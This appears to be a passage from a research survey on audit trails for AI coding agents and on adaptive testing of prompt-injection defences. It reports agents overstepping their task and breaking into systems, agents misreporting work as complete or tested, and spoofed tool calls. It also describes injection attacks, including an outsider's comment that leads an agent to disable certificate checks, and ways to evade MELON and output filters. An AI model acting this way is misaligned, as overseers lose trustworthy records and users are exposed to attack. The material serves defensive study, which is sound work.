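An agent may act differently when rerun, so an investigator cannot find out what happened in a pipeline by repeating the run. The investigator needs an audit trail, a record from which an authorised person can reconstruct what the agent did, on what input and under whose authority. Many teams already keep traces of their agents for debugging, but these are weaker evidence. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) points out that an administrator can change or delete such a trace without leaving any sign. It reviews the documentation of eleven tracing tools as of June 2026 and finds none that offered cryptographic protection against this.

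### Four questions about one commit

Suppose a repair agent's commit reaches a project's main branch with the message "Fix timeout in download tests". The commit lengthens a timeout, but it also turns off the check that a download server's certificate is genuine, so anyone who can intercept the connection can supply a different file. When a user notices three weeks later, an auditor has to find out what the agent did, which inputs and model version led to it, why the agent chose it, and who is responsible for it.

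The auditor can look at the Git history, the pipeline log and, if the team kept one, the session record that the harness wrote while the agent ran:

| Question | Git history | Pipeline log | Agent's session record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The exact lines it changed, but no action that left the files alone | The jobs that ran and their output, often with the agent's whole run as one step | Each tool call and its result, if the harness captured them |
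| Which inputs and model led to it? | The code it started from | The event that started the job, and the model if the workflow names one | The prompt, the text the agent read and usually the model |
| Why did it choose this? | A commit message, which the agent may have written | Whatever the agent printed | The model's stated reasons, if the provider releases them |
| Who answers for it? | The names of an author and a committer, possibly a bot's | The account that set off the run, and any recorded approval | The account that ran the session |

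Git answers the first question well for code but helps little with the third. `git blame` finds the commit that last changed each line, but *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) notes that it does not link the change to the failure that prompted it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) adds that a commit does not identify the harness, model and tools that produced it, and that a prompt injection can alter the code without leaving a trace in the changed lines.

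Suppose the session record in this case shows that the agent read an outsider's comment shortly before it edited the download code. The outsider claimed that the project's test server had no valid certificate and that the tests would keep failing until the code stopped checking for one. Only the session record connects the comment to the edit, and it establishes that the agent read the comment first, but not that the comment caused the edit.

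### How a build gets its provenance

The project's next release includes the commit. Many projects publish a provenance attestation with each release, a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs a software artifact was produced. Two standards usually work together here. The in-toto framework sets the general form of a signed statement about a step in making software. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets out what a statement about a build should contain. For this release, the process runs as follows:

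1. The build service fetches the source code at a particular commit and builds the package.
2. It calculates a hash of the finished package and enters it as the statement's "subject", the thing the statement is about.
3. It adds a "predicate", which holds the actual claims. In SLSA provenance these cover the builder, the build definition, its parameters and its dependencies, as *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists them.
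4. It signs the statement. With the signing system Sigstore, the service uses a short-lived key tied to its identity, and a public log records the signature, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).
5. Someone who downloads the package recalculates its hash, checks the signature and compares the builder and repository with the ones they expected.

If users refuse packages without provenance, these checks would expose a package that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen publishing token. The unauthorised Cline release was published with this kind of token.

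They do not help with the certificate check. All five steps succeed, and every claim in the statement is true, including that the package came from that commit and that the project's own release workflow built it. But SLSA provenance has no field for a comment that an agent read before it wrote the source. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating an attestation as proof that software meets its requirements, that a person authorised it or that the system is safe.

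*Kettle* (2026) describes how a package can carry further in-toto statements about its code review or test results. These statements are only as useful as the review or tests they record. If a review agent has obeyed an outsider's instruction file, its approval is worthless even though the signed statement records it accurately.

Attackers have already shipped malware with valid provenance, although by taking over a build rather than influencing an agent. In May 2026, someone attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, through a pull request from a fork. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker's code poisoned a cache that the release workflow later restored, took an identity token from the runner's memory and published directly to npm. The 84 malicious packages carried attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

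Several security companies reported that the provenance met SLSA's Build Level 3, and the SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. StepSecurity, one of those companies, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance shows which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. A careful investigator could still find a fault in TanStack's build. In the certificate check example, the build was sound, so the investigator has to look further back, at how the source came to be written.

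### Signing the agent's session

Kainan and Hershman propose to extend attestation to that earlier stage. In their design, a program attached to the harness collects the log of every agent session that contributed to a commit and uploads the logs to a registry. Once the commit exists, the program signs an in-toto statement with the commit as its subject. The statement contains a hash of each log and lists the harness, models, tools, accountable owner and any reviewers. Before a merge or release, a gate fetches the statement, checks the signature and recalculates the hash of every log. It blocks the change if the statement is missing or a log's hash does not match.

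With such a system, the auditor could trace the suspicious commit directly to the session in which the agent read the comment. If a plugin turned out to be malicious, the team could also find every session that used it and every commit those sessions produced.

GitHub counts a required check as passed if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the gate's check has to report a failure when evidence is missing. Developers also rewrite their local commit history before sharing it, which changes the commits' identifiers, so Kainan and Hershman attach the evidence to the commit that reaches the main branch.

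A signature on a statement shows that a particular signer produced it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. A session that bypasses the collecting program leaves no log. The program, its signing key and the stored logs must also be out of the agent's reach, which is hard to arrange on a shared runner, as the Codex exploit chain showed.

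The design has another weakness that signing cannot fix. Kainan and Hershman suggest having a model read the session logs and judge whether the agent followed rules that ordinary code cannot check, such as keeping to its task. Those logs contain whatever text the agent read, so the outsider's comment would also reach the second model and could influence the verdict that the system then signs.

Both researchers work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the design needs. Their paper describes the components but does not report on them in operation.

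### A hash chain worked by hand

Other proposals protect the log itself with a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry affects every later hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256. In a simplified example, each event is a number, and each new hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the event's number and keeping the last two digits, starting from a hash of zero.

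| Entry | Event | Event's number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the outsider's comment | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent edits the download code | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | Tests pass | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Suppose somebody later rewrites entry 2 so that the agent appears to have edited only the documentation, an event with the number 46. The entry's hash should now be 30, because 7 × 12 + 46 = 130. The log still contains 29, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch.

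A more careful forger would also replace the stored hashes. The third hash becomes 40, because 7 × 30 + 30 = 240, and the log is consistent again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 33, kept where the forger could not change it. The hash-chained audit log in Madatha's control plane has the same weakness. Calculating its hashes requires no secret key, so anyone able to replace the entire file could produce a valid chain.

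*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps the outside copy on a public blockchain. It groups events into batches and combines each batch's hashes into one. It then combines that hash with the previous batch's result and publishes the new value, so a missing batch also becomes visible. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30.

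Few pipelines need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for an internal audit. They see a use for a blockchain when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on who will hold the record.

Hashes cannot make the log complete, however they are arranged. If the agent had also sent a file to an outside server and the recorder had missed the transfer, the log would have the same three entries and the chain would still end in 33. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

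The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The tests in entry 3 may never have run, and the harness may have copied "Tests pass" from the agent's own message. The final hash would still be 33. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), which also stores its records on a blockchain, calls this weakness the "fabrication-before-commit gap". Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls the machine, the system can protect earlier entries but cannot ensure that new ones are true. If an outsider gains control of a runner through a malicious issue, she can falsify the entries written after that, which may be the most important ones.

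A recorder outside the agent's control reduces this risk. For instance, a harness can log a test command's actual output and ignore what the agent writes about it. In Alssadi and colleagues' system, a program copies test failures from the testing tool without passing them through the model.

### Replaying a recorded run

NovaFabric adds a way to replay a recorded run, which it stores in a sealed package with a signature and a trusted timestamp. Its "mocked" mode uses the model's stored answers instead of generating new ones, which removes the variation a live model would introduce. An investigator could use this to see how the harness responded to each answer, but not why the model gave it.

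The prototype replayed all ten scenarios without calling a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system did not yet replace the tools' live results with stored ones. A replay that still calls real tools could repeat a harmful action, so an investigator would need to run it on an isolated machine.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili also measured how complete the records were, which few papers in this area do. NovaFabric captured every expected call to models and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. But it captured only about 65% of all the evidence the ten scenarios were meant to produce, because it did not yet cover some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

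### Forty-five working sessions

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of real session records. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, studied every transcript of GitHub Copilot's agent mode on one author's computer. The 45 sessions date from April to October 2026 and contain 20,577 tool executions. The researchers divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

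A program with fixed rules measured how often an agent handed work back without checking it. The program looked for any check after the last edit, such as running the changed script, opening a page in a browser or starting a test, and found none in 25.1% of the episodes. The first author then reviewed 30 episodes with each label by hand, without relying on the program's labels. The label "unverified" was right in 83.3% of its sample and "verified" in 96.7%. Correcting for both kinds of error gives 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033, or about 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

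The agent's own progress reports were even less reliable. It kept a task list and marked items complete as it went. Of 322 tasks it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. An auditor who treated those marks as a record of finished, tested work would often be wrong.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a check. The program's first version put the unverified share at 42.1%, mainly because it missed informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks the final version detected. The final version may understate the problem because it counts failed checks, but it may also overstate it because it misses anything the developer tested by hand. The sessions come from one developer using one product interactively, so the rates may not apply to agents in a pipeline.

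Of 3,548 requests by the agent to edit a file, 40 (1.1%) failed or never finished, so a log that records edits when the agent requests them would include some that never happened.

The researchers also found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had written, typically 8.8 days earlier. A rule that linked two sessions if the second started within ten minutes of the first ending found only six of these pairs. If the outsider's comment had led one agent to write a file, and a second agent had read it a week later and changed the download code, an auditor who looked only at sessions from the day of the change would have missed the connection.

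### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The session record may contain the agent's explanation of an action, for example that it removed the certificate check because the test server could not pass it. There is some reason to believe such an explanation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, and those steps become part of the context for its next output. They can therefore influence the action, unlike a justification written afterwards. On a task too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to write out much of its working.

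The argument fails if the model can act on something it leaves out of its written reasoning. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention it. Other experiments from 2025, however, found that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning when a task required written steps. An auditor can therefore find an openly stated plan by reading the reasoning, but a harmless explanation is much weaker evidence because it may omit the influence the auditor is looking for.

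An agent needs little reasoning to change a line of code because a comment recommended it, so this case is closer to the hint experiments than to the hard tasks. The manipulated review in GitInject shows the same difficulty. Claude's verdict sounded like a judgement about the code, and only a run without the instruction file confirmed the real cause.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed in quality and concerns agents' accounts of their work more than their private reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory used two coding agents to add test cases to a program that simulates tritium in fusion energy systems. They kept the complete session logs and also had AI write human-readable summaries. They report that the summaries "abbreviated or obscured" the agents' actual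 decisions in notable ways, but they give no count or examples, so this is an observation from two cases and not a measured rate.

One proposal is to tell the agent, in the AGENTS.md file, to preserve important decisions in its summaries. The same source reports that agents sometimes neglected instructions in that file during long sessions, so this remedy is doubtful. Keeping the original log is safer, because an auditor can then check the summary against it.

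A transcript can also be wrong about what an agent did. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The reviewers found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Those agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and had already gone beyond their task, so the figure does not apply to ordinary coding. The finding is still a reason to take the record of tool calls from the harness rather than from text the model wrote.

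Designers of audit systems disagree about whether to store reasoning. Alssadi and colleagues save the model's explanation of each repair word for word. Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed. They leave out its reasoning because the form varies between models, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Storing the explanation seems more useful where the provider allows it, as long as the record labels it as the model's claim and keeps it separate from observed events.

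A better way to investigate the cause is to run the agent several times with the original input and several times with the suspected part changed. Suppose the agent removes the certificate check in nine of ten runs with the outsider's comment and in none of ten without it. If the comment made no difference, the chance that all nine removals would occur in the runs with the comment would be about 1 in 17,000. This would be strong evidence that the comment can produce the change, whatever explanation the model outputs. The test requires the complete original input and access to the same model version, and a team may have lost both by the time it investigates.

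### Who answers for the commit

Bhave and colleagues hold the person who directs the work accountable as its author, however much of the code an agent wrote. This rule suits a developer who works alongside an agent and submits the result. In an automated pipeline, however, the person whose action started the run may be a stranger who opened an issue. The maintainers who configured the workflow and the one who merged the change are more plausible candidates, but no log can establish which of them is accountable.

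A team can name an owner for each agent in advance. Kainan and Hershman's statement requires an owner but permits an empty list of reviewers. One of their examples lists the same developer as owner and reviewer, so a complete and correctly signed record can describe a change that nobody else examined. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a signature tied to the specific action, which is harder to dispute than a name in a text field.

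Responsibility also extends beyond the team. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats traceable identity and auditability as separate principles, and describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deploying organisations, cloud platforms and open-source projects. In the example, the model's provider may know exactly which model version answered, while GitHub knows which account posted the comment, so the auditor may need records from both.

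### Secrets, personal data and storage

A full session log is itself a security risk. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Of these, 208 were high-confidence matches, which came from five distinct tokens. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were the developer's prompts, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were inputs to its tools, so a secret that entered a session once could appear in many places.

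Secrets in session logs are a particular concern for public projects. Bhave and colleagues committed their session files to an open-source repository so that anyone could trace the work. They report no leaked secrets, but a team that does the same needs to scan each log for secrets before publishing it, because deleting a file later does not remove it from Git's history or from other people's copies.

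One way to avoid the problem is to store less. The Soei prototype removes prompts, messages and file contents before it writes its hash-chained log, and keeps mainly the type, time and result of each event. Its log contained no credential matches and was 15.2 MB, a fifth the size of the original transcripts. But the auditor could use such a log to establish only part of what the agent did, and could not recover the outsider's comment or much of the agent's other input.

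Encryption preserves more of the evidence. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event separately and puts only its hash in the chain. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those three and verify them without reading the rest. Somebody still has to keep the encrypted content and the master key, because if either is lost, the chain proves only that some content once existed.

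Logs also contain personal data, such as developers' names, email addresses and whatever users put in their bug reports. A team may have to delete some of this data on request. Once a log is deleted, nobody can check it against its hash. Kainan and Hershman point out that their signed statement, which summarizes the models, tools and results, remains after the log is deleted. The statement also names the owner and reviewers, often by email address, so it may raise the same privacy question.

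Storage is the smallest of these problems for a single developer. In the Intel study, one developer's transcripts took up about 76 MB over five months. Storage needs grow with the number of agents, and Bhave and colleagues found that raw logs quickly became a burden on their repository. They suggest keeping recent logs in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. But attacks can be discovered late, and simplified logs may lack the details needed to investigate them. Sessions in the Intel study could run for weeks, and a tool that reloaded only 2 MiB of each transcript would have lost up to 48.1% of the data.

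### Which logging duties apply

Writers on agent logs cite the European Union's AI Act more often than any other law, but it does not currently require software teams to log their coding agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Other articles require providers and deployers of these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to Kainan and Hershman, who worked from the text as amended in July 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

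Even then, the duties apply to a high-risk system while it is in operation, and do not automatically extend to a tool that helped develop another product. A company that uses a coding agent to build high-risk software may therefore have to log what the finished software does, but not what the agent does. Kainan and Hershman do not offer this as legal advice, but their reading is more credible because it goes against JFrog's commercial interest.

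The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which affects more software makers, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they must also document their products' components and handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period. The Act does not specify a log of agent sessions, though a manufacturer investigating an incident might well need one.

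Voluntary standards sometimes go further. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, calls for logs of AI interactions with their session context. For security-critical actions that an AI system initiates, it also calls for records of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not prescribe a session log. A customer can make either standard binding through a contract.

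Some industries already have stricter rules about how people develop software. The program in the Idaho study follows NQA-1, an American quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires documented procedures, traceable changes and verification by someone other than the author. The standard was written for human developers, but Bhave and colleagues interpret it to require a record of AI involvement and the session logs with each commit. They recommend an automatic check to enforce this because an agent may fail to save its own log.

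## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

An audit trail helps a team only after an attack, so the team has to rely on tests to choose a defence beforehand. Many published tests replay a fixed list of malicious texts and count how many work, but a real outsider can write new ones. Such an adaptive attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and changes her attack in response.

### Robustness as a worst case

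Against such an attacker, the success rate of the best attack matters more than the average. For a defence D and an attack budget B, adaptive robustness depends on one number:

R(D, B) = the highest success rate that any attack within budget B reaches against D

A lower R means a more robust defence. D includes the model and harness that the defence protects. An attack is a whole procedure, so the attacker may submit a text, look at the result, revise the text and try again.

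A fixed list contains only a few of the possible attacks. The success rate of the best attack on the list can't exceed R but may fall far below it, so the list gives a lower bound on the danger when a maintainer needs an upper bound. Benchmarks usually report the average over the list, which is lower still. If one attack in 100 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all will find the one that works and can then succeed every time.

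The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly change the result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others.

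For a result to be meaningful, researchers must also state what the attacker knows, what feedback she gets and what she wants to achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internal values, those who can see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the final output. The goal matters because getting an agent to print a harmless word may be easier than getting it to leak a key without mentioning the leak.

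It is realistic to assume that an attacker targeting a public pipeline is well informed and can make many attempts. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow file, which often contains the agent's prompt. The attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the repository, as Khan did with Cline's, where the maintainers won't see her failures. Limiting how many issues she can open therefore does little to reduce the number of attacks she can try. She still has no access to a hosted model's internal values.

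### How the defences work

Some defences try to make the model resist injected instructions. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on examples of such instructions, while other defences change its prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that the model is more likely to carry out that task.

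Filters check text on its way into or out of the model. Many input filters, such as PIGuard and PromptGuard, are small language models that classify text as safe or malicious. An output filter can be as simple as a program that blocks any answer containing a known secret. MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the agent twice. In the second run, the model only has to summarise the tool results from the first. If it makes one of the same tool calls anyway, MELON infers that the call came from an instruction hidden in those results.

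A different approach accepts that an attacker may fool the model and uses ordinary code outside it to limit which actions untrusted data can cause. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, does this by dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. In a triage workflow, the privileged model would receive the maintainers' task but not the text of the issue. It would write a short program to fetch the issue, ask the quarantined model for a label and apply it. The quarantined model would read the issue but have no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the quarantined model cannot influence the sequence of actions. A malicious issue could change the label but could not add a step that runs a command.

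A changed value can still do harm. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of injected text that replaces a recipient's address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter executes the plan and, at each tool call, calls a policy function that uses these records to allow or deny it. The policy would catch the replaced address.

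Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules, without changing the agent's design. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a rule can allow a tool, forbid it or allow it only with certain arguments, and can specify what happens after a refusal. For an issue labeller, a rule could allow the labelling tool only with the number of the issue that started the workflow. Unlike CaMeL, Progent does not track where a call's arguments came from.

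### Defences that rely on recognising an attack

In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Ten targeted prompt injection and two targeted jailbreaks. All of them relied on prompts, training or detectors, so CaMeL and Progent were not among them.

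The automated attacks ran in a loop. A program proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the most promising candidates to propose new ones. In the search version, a language model wrote the new candidates after reading feedback on earlier attempts. In another version, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks.

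Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulator that Isbarov and colleagues later compared with live workflows. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of them. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four input filters tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

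Knowing how the MELON defence works raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95% against an agent running Llama 3.3 70B. The more successful attack told the model to ignore the injected instruction if its task was to write a summary. The harmful call then appeared only in the normal run, so MELON found no matching call in its summary run.

More than 500 human attackers entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes and together solved all 40 challenges. They collectively succeeded in every case in a selected set, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

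Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took, so these rates do not estimate the chance that a stranger's next issue will hijack an agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with a much smaller budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the attacks and had six rounds to improve each one. It was not told which defence was in place, and after each round it received only the number of times the text had succeeded. Each text also had to work across several user requests, as one planted in public would.

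The table shows four of the ten defences they tested, with GPT-4o mini as the defending model:

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, an input filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, an input filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's plan and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

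Without any defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all four defences still stopped many attacks. The result also depended on the defending model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored well in that test.

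Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on R, because a better attack may exist. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of tries against GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, the best of these succeeded 23.1% of the time, less than half as often as AutoDojo. A team that had tested with only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the danger.

### Better models and better attackers

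Most of the models in those experiments were small or are now old, and newer models resist many more attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that year in which 464 people attacked 13 models that were current at the time. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios included coding agents that read comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

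Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini in all 37. The share of scenarios with a successful attack is closer to R than the share of successful attempts, because an attacker who has found a text that works has no reason to go back to the ones that failed. The text may not work every time, though. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

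The participants saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that an outsider may lack. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid it in its final answer, so an agent that leaked a key and then mentioned it would have counted as a success for the defence. In an unattended pipeline, an attacker may have the key before anyone reads the answer, so the measured rates could understate the risk there.

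Attacks developed on strong models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks developed on weaker models rarely worked on strong ones. The attacks that worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. A team that tests a strong model with attacks developed on a weak one therefore learns little about the strong model's security.

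Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models. The competition's attacks had by then become another fixed list. In November the researchers, all at Google DeepMind, published the results of a new adaptive test in which groups of agents searched for attacks together.

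For each scenario, eight teams of two agents had up to 320 attempts in total. The agents could see which texts had come closest to success, and they left notes for one another. In one scenario, the defending agent had to book a tutoring session, and the attackers had to make it record blood pressure and heart rate values in a health log. The defending model had to call the right tool with nearly exact arguments for the attack to count. The table shows the results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker:

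| Defending model | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. When Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. Argon was a better attacker partly because it could make the unwanted call look like a step the user's task required. Khan's issue title for Cline had worked in much the same way.

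The attackers' goals in these scenarios were harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse than if the attacker had asked for a password. Google had also switched off the protections that normally surround its models. Argon eventually failed in 34% of scenarios, but this is therefore not an estimate of how often Google's products would fail. In a pipeline, however, harmless-looking actions such as installing a package or running a project's checks can start an attack.

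Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with those protections on. A version of the swarm that used GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts at each, and succeeded in six. An older, publicly available attack tool succeeded in two.

### Filters that search for a secret

A check in ordinary code is harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, one of which had no defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and defender, with its safety filters off. The defender's prompt contained three secrets, which the attacker tried to extract by messaging the defender directly rather than through an issue or a file.

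The attacker sent ten messages per round and kept the most successful for the next round. Every defence that relied on a single prompting technique or on screening the input eventually failed. Screening failed in round 39 and prompt sandwiching in round 277. In a 25-round test, sandwiching had leaked only a fragment of the prompt.

Only the two set-ups with an output filter had no recorded leaks. The filter blocked any answer containing a piece of the prompt. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in the final stress test, but also describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

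The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems. The program that scored the attacks searched for the same pieces of text as the filter, so the filter blocked almost anything the program could have counted as a leak. Both would have missed a secret that the model wrote backwards or encoded, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with a shell can easily encode text, so a pipeline that relies on such a filter has the same weakness.

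Another result fits poorly with their conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke. With all the defences except the output filter combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest severity score was 0.10, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the attacks extracted small parts of the prompt but no secret that the scoring program could detect. Combining weak defences clearly helped, but that does not make the combination safe, since a longer test might have broken it.

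### Who writes the policy

CaMeL and Progent restrict actions rather than search for particular words, and so far they have held up better than filters and prompts. In AutoDojo's tests, CaMeL gave the most protection overall. With GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent. The protection these designs provide from outside the model depends first on the policy they enforce, so the results don't show that the problem is solved.

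If a rule permits too much, code that enforces it correctly will still let the attack through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, even with tools that check the rules for errors. Progent can instead have a language model write them. In the prompts from *Progent* (2025), the model first reads the user's request and sets limits on the relevant tools. After a tool call, it reads the result and writes new limits if it decides they need to change.

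The attacker can exploit that last stage because the result of a tool call may contain her text. She has to mislead the model twice, once to get an update and once to get the update she wants. But the defence then depends on a model's ability to recognise malicious instructions, which the design was supposed to avoid.

Narisetty and colleagues aimed an attack at this weakness. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and as the writer of Progent's policy. Their injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, in the hope that the policy would expand to include it. They tested simulated banking, messaging and office tasks and ran the whole experiment three times:

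| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which succeeded slightly less often than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the attack was weak, and its low success rate is weaker evidence for Progent's security. They wrote the attack by hand and did not use a program to improve it. The office tasks did not help the comparison because no attack on them worked even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and describe the results as preliminary.

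Progent's developers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on an agent using GPT-4o. But neither result comes from an attacker as persistent as those in the studies of filters and prompts.

A pipeline has an advantage here over a personal assistant, which handles a new request every time. A labelling workflow does the same job thousands of times, so its maintainers can write the policy once, review it like any other code and prevent the model from changing it. This removes the weakness that Narisetty and colleagues attacked, if the maintainers can say in advance what the agent will need to do.

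### When the issue decides the task

Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. A fully specified task names the action and all its details. In less specified tasks, the user names the action but leaves a detail to the text, such as the amount on a bill. In the vaguest tasks, which they call "action-open", the text determines the action, as when a user tells the agent to complete everything on a to-do list.

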